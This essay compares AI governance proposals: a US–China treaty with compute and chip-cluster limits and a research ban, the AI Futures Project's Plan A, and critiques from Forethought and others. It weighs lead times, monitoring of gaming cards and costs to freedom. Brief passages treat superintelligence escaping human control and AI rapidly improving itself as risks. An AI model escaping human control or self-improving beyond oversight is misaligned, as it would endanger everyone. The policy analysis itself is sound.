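The published draft sets the limit at 16 H100s, up from eight in the version Scher presented in August 2025. Unlike that version, it covers any chips that can train or run AI, once a group of them exceeds the limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the same as 40 RTX 5090s. Someone with 41 of these gaming cards in one building might therefore have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Someone with one card would be unaffected, since the card would need about four years to reach even 10²² FLOP.

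The treaty also restricts research that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs. It covers work on decentralised training and better AI chips too. Countries would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

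The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind this campaign, has its own draft treaty. Article IV has the same limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but Article VIII covers more research, including any gain in the efficiency of AI, all approaches to AI other than machine learning, and training methods designed for consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues don't name training methods for consumer hardware, but they suggest that regulators might later restrict research into consumer chips that are good at training AI.

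Another of the book's supplements, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, explains why its plan depends on stopping soon. Smaller and smaller numbers of chips will become dangerous as algorithms improve, so plans that start later would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, by contrast, would require companies to publish their research under a 2029 deal between the United States and China. Companies would keep building more capable AI, up to a shared ceiling that rises gradually. After 2030, large companies would train no new open-weight models, although people could keep the ones they had. Astral Codex Ten explains that open algorithms are meant to replace open weights as a protection against monopoly, because any company with enough computing power could reproduce the leader's work. *Plan A* predicts that about ten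 companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035.

This difference matters a lot for home computers. Under the treaty, publishing a method that cut the cost of training a hundredfold would be illegal. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish it, even if the body that runs the deal then stopped them from using it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a country or company that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods almost at once. Anyone with a powerful enough computer at home could do the same.

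Plan A tries to slow algorithms down by steering companies towards bigger training runs instead. Forethought leans towards doing the reverse at first, freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. It admits that software leaks more easily to secret projects. One of its remedies is to favour methods that work only at large scale, which would also be of little use on a gaming card. The plan's supporters take the criticism seriously, and *Additional research for Plan A* suggests that a version that mainly restricted computing power would be easier to enforce.

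### Why not wait until the danger is closer?

One participant in the argument over training superintelligence on a laptop suggested that a ban could come in stages, with evidence of approaching danger triggering each one. If home training looked likely within a few years, governments would stop the research that makes training cheaper. If it looked a few decades away, they would use the time to develop chips that run only *signed code*, programs carrying a digital signature from an approved authority. The signed-code rule might apply to AI chips costing more than $1,000. iPhones and games consoles already work much like this, and their owners rarely complain.

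Other participants thought the comparison was too generous. No law requires people to buy a locked phone, and anyone who dislikes it can use an ordinary computer. Requiring signed code would also affect far more people than nuclear inspections do, because chips that multiply large grids of numbers are useful for many things besides AI, such as rendering films. But one sceptic accepted that little would change in practice if people could still easily buy unrestricted ordinary processors.

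A price limit also becomes less effective as chips get cheaper. If performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, a card as fast as the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, would cost less than $1,000 about two years later.

The bigger problem with waiting is lead time. A research ban probably has to pass four to six years before the danger arrives, and a rule for consumer chips 11 to 22 years before. "A few years" of notice is therefore too little for a research ban, and "a few decades" is only just enough for a chip rule. Staging could work if the first stage came early enough to gain time for the next. For example, halting research in the late 2020s might delay home training until the 2040s, which would leave time to replace hardware.

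Scher and colleagues also favour stages, but theirs depend on political will. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and shared information, move on to confidential reports about their most important AI systems, and only then negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a dangerous ability to appear, because governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it.

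Waiting also has political disadvantages. Barnett expects restraint to become less popular as economies and armed forces come to depend on AI and investors bet on further progress. But a visible danger might persuade people who aren't persuaded by forecasts. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody expects Plan A to pass before the risks are clearer, so for now the practical question is how much to prepare.

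### Would governments see it coming?

Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it. Barnett says the danger is hard to locate because nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it, or reliably measure whether a finished model could do enough AI research to produce something catastrophic.

The date when dangerous home training becomes possible is easier to predict, though. Researchers can measure how quickly the computing needed for training falls, and anyone can look up the speed of a gaming card. The main unknown is how much computing a dangerous system takes. But if home hardware catches up by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, a hundredfold error in that figure moves the date by only about two to four years, which is short compared with the lead time for consumer chips. Uncertainty about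 the catch-up rate matters more, but officials can update that estimate every year. So a government willing to act many years ahead could have a rough date to work with.

Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say there would be plenty of warning if the computing needed fell by a factor of exactly three each year. They worry more that another jump like the transformer, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress, could arrive with little notice.

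People disagree about how often to expect such a jump, and so about dates. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes a reply whose writer argues that sudden improvements that work with far less computing than the frontier uses have been rare, and sees no reason why Plan A would make them more common. Others expect theoretical work to produce a much more efficient kind of AI. Even the supporter of staged action calls this the "big 'if'" and says it might justify giving up substantial civil liberties, though only after governments have done the basics.

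### Limits that have to keep falling

If the treaty's limits came into force but research continued, a system that takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need less than 10²⁴ in under six years at a catch-up rate of 3, or in three and a half years at a rate of 6. Companies could then train it legally if the inspectors approved.

The limit on chips would also have to fall. Scher and colleagues calculate that the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored has to shrink threefold each year to keep the same level of protection. If the limit starts at 16 H100s, which are about as fast as 80 RTX 5090s, inspectors would have to start watching single gaming cards after four years, or after two and a half if the limit shrank sixfold each year. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so anyway.

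That is their main reason for banning research. If chips stopped improving and a ban cut the rate to 1.5, the limit would reach one gaming card after 11 years, or after 24 years if the ban cut the rate to 1.2.

Somebody also has to keep lowering the limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one under which governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the training threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. Fast-moving technology probably needs a procedure like this, though it would let one official decide for a month which computers are legal.

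One critic of such powers, who helped advise the American government on export controls for AI chips, argues that the usual comparison with uranium fails. Large quantities of uranium are useful only for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and after months of looking for a way to detect only the dangerous ones without invading everybody's privacy, the critic concluded that there probably isn't one. The critic also fears that whoever controlled the world's computing would have enormous power and, in a period when democracies are weakening, might use it to stay in charge permanently. The critic still supports some export controls and checks on customers.

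Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules for AI chips would resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but hasn't produced a police state. The essay guesses that chip rules like Plan A's would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is the greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

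The comparison with medicines is convincing for data centres, where a few companies own most of the chips. It is much less convincing for gaming cards, whose owners are more like patients than pharmacies. Acting early would protect ordinary people from intrusive controls if a research ban worked. If the ban only partly worked, acting early would create the institutions that later had to inspect homes.

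### Can a country ban research?

Scher admits that banning AI research sounds crazy, but argues that it has precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The government also controlled the export of encryption methods until the 1990s, and the main court challenge to those controls ended without a Supreme Court ruling. Scher concludes that it is unclear whether such restrictions are compatible with the American right to free speech.

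Governments also have options short of a ban. In 2014 the United States stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but did not prohibit them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped pay former weapons scientists to do other work, and the book's supplement suggests doing the same for AI researchers.

*Why a research ban?* guesses that making it illegal to publish better AI algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. It gives no evidence for the figure, which is hard to check in advance. Scher and colleagues count about 70,000 attendees at the top AI conferences, and 0.1% of them would be 70 people. That is a sizeable group, given that the head of one AI laboratory has said that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the budget for a frontier model. But without salaries, chips or colleagues, they would work much more slowly.

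The supporter of staged action is about 85% confident that stopping large-scale investment would be enough, because independent researchers would not develop dangerous AI soon. That estimate assumes that governments maintain the rules and that AI research acquires a stigma like that of nuclear weapons. The supporter expects that AI research won't acquire this stigma by default.

Inspectors would probably notice a secret project with hundreds of researchers and thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different approach to AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. Such projects are also the most likely to produce a method that works on home computers, so the research that is most important to ban would be the hardest for inspectors to detect.

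Secrecy also has drawbacks. Replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader proposed limiting advanced AI research to people with security clearance, with American and Chinese officials permanently present in each other's laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, responded that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but he was open to stricter rules if governments would support them and could reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew how to build superintelligence cheaply, each could do so without the other noticing.

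Secrecy already makes AI harder to oversee. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how evaluators at METR had to justify in advance each fact they wanted to publish about AI companies. They could ask about dangers they already suspected but had little chance of finding ones they hadn't thought of. A legal ban on publishing research could extend that problem to everyone outside government.

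### Would better AI protect people from home-made AI?

By the time a home computer can train a dangerous AI system, companies with data centres will presumably have far better systems. They could use these to fix software, spot attacks and design medicines, so a home-made system might pose little threat. This argument against an early ban is strong when the threat is hacking, because defenders can get the best models first.

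Scher and colleagues reply that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have the new ability before defenders have finished using it to prepare. Discovering a vaccine quickly doesn't help much if producing and distributing it takes months.

A ban also gives up some of this protection, because defenders would have only existing models and whatever exceptions the treaty allowed, while anyone who evaded the ban could eventually overtake them. Countries can try to combine a halt with building defences, but a strict halt works best if almost everyone stops developing AI, including the leading companies whose continued work would strengthen those defences. People who mainly fear criminals and terrorists have good reason to want defenders to have powerful AI, but people who expect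 superintelligence to escape human control see that AI as the main danger.

### Open weights and the cost of being wrong

Open-weight models let people use AI without asking a company or a government for permission. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, says that "they enable innovation and prevent power concentration", and adds that keeping them requires strong defences against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for "selective openness" and for making sure that present decisions "do not foreclose the possibility of safe openness tomorrow".

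Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but calls its ban on new open-weight models "a genuine cost to freedom". The ban might make little difference, because if training a leading model costs $10 billion by 2030, companies may stop giving them away whatever the law says. But the essay also warns that a government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish algorithms, which would concentrate power in the remaining companies.

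Barnett wants to preserve governments' ability to restrict AI later, while *Beyond the Binary* argues for preserving their ability to permit openness later. A common argument for putting the ability to restrict first is that a legislature can repeal a ban, but nobody can recall released weights. This holds for an ordinary national law, but Scher and colleagues' treaty is designed to be much harder to undo. It has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto a looser limit. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips.

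Better forecasts would narrow the disagreement about how soon a breakthrough might come, and trials of chip locks and inspections would show whether governments could safely wait. This evidence would do less to settle how much freedom to give up for safety. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and would halt AI for decades to avoid it. The former government adviser thinks permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction, and that harsh controls are probably the greater risk.

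People with the same values may still disagree because they estimate the danger differently. Plan A would let the world's computing grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought calculates that if the deal then collapsed, AI could improve itself some 25 times faster than it would have in 2030. That adds little to the danger if uncontrolled AI is already 99% likely to kill everyone, but if the chance is 10%, a failed attempt at slowing down could leave people much worse off than no attempt.
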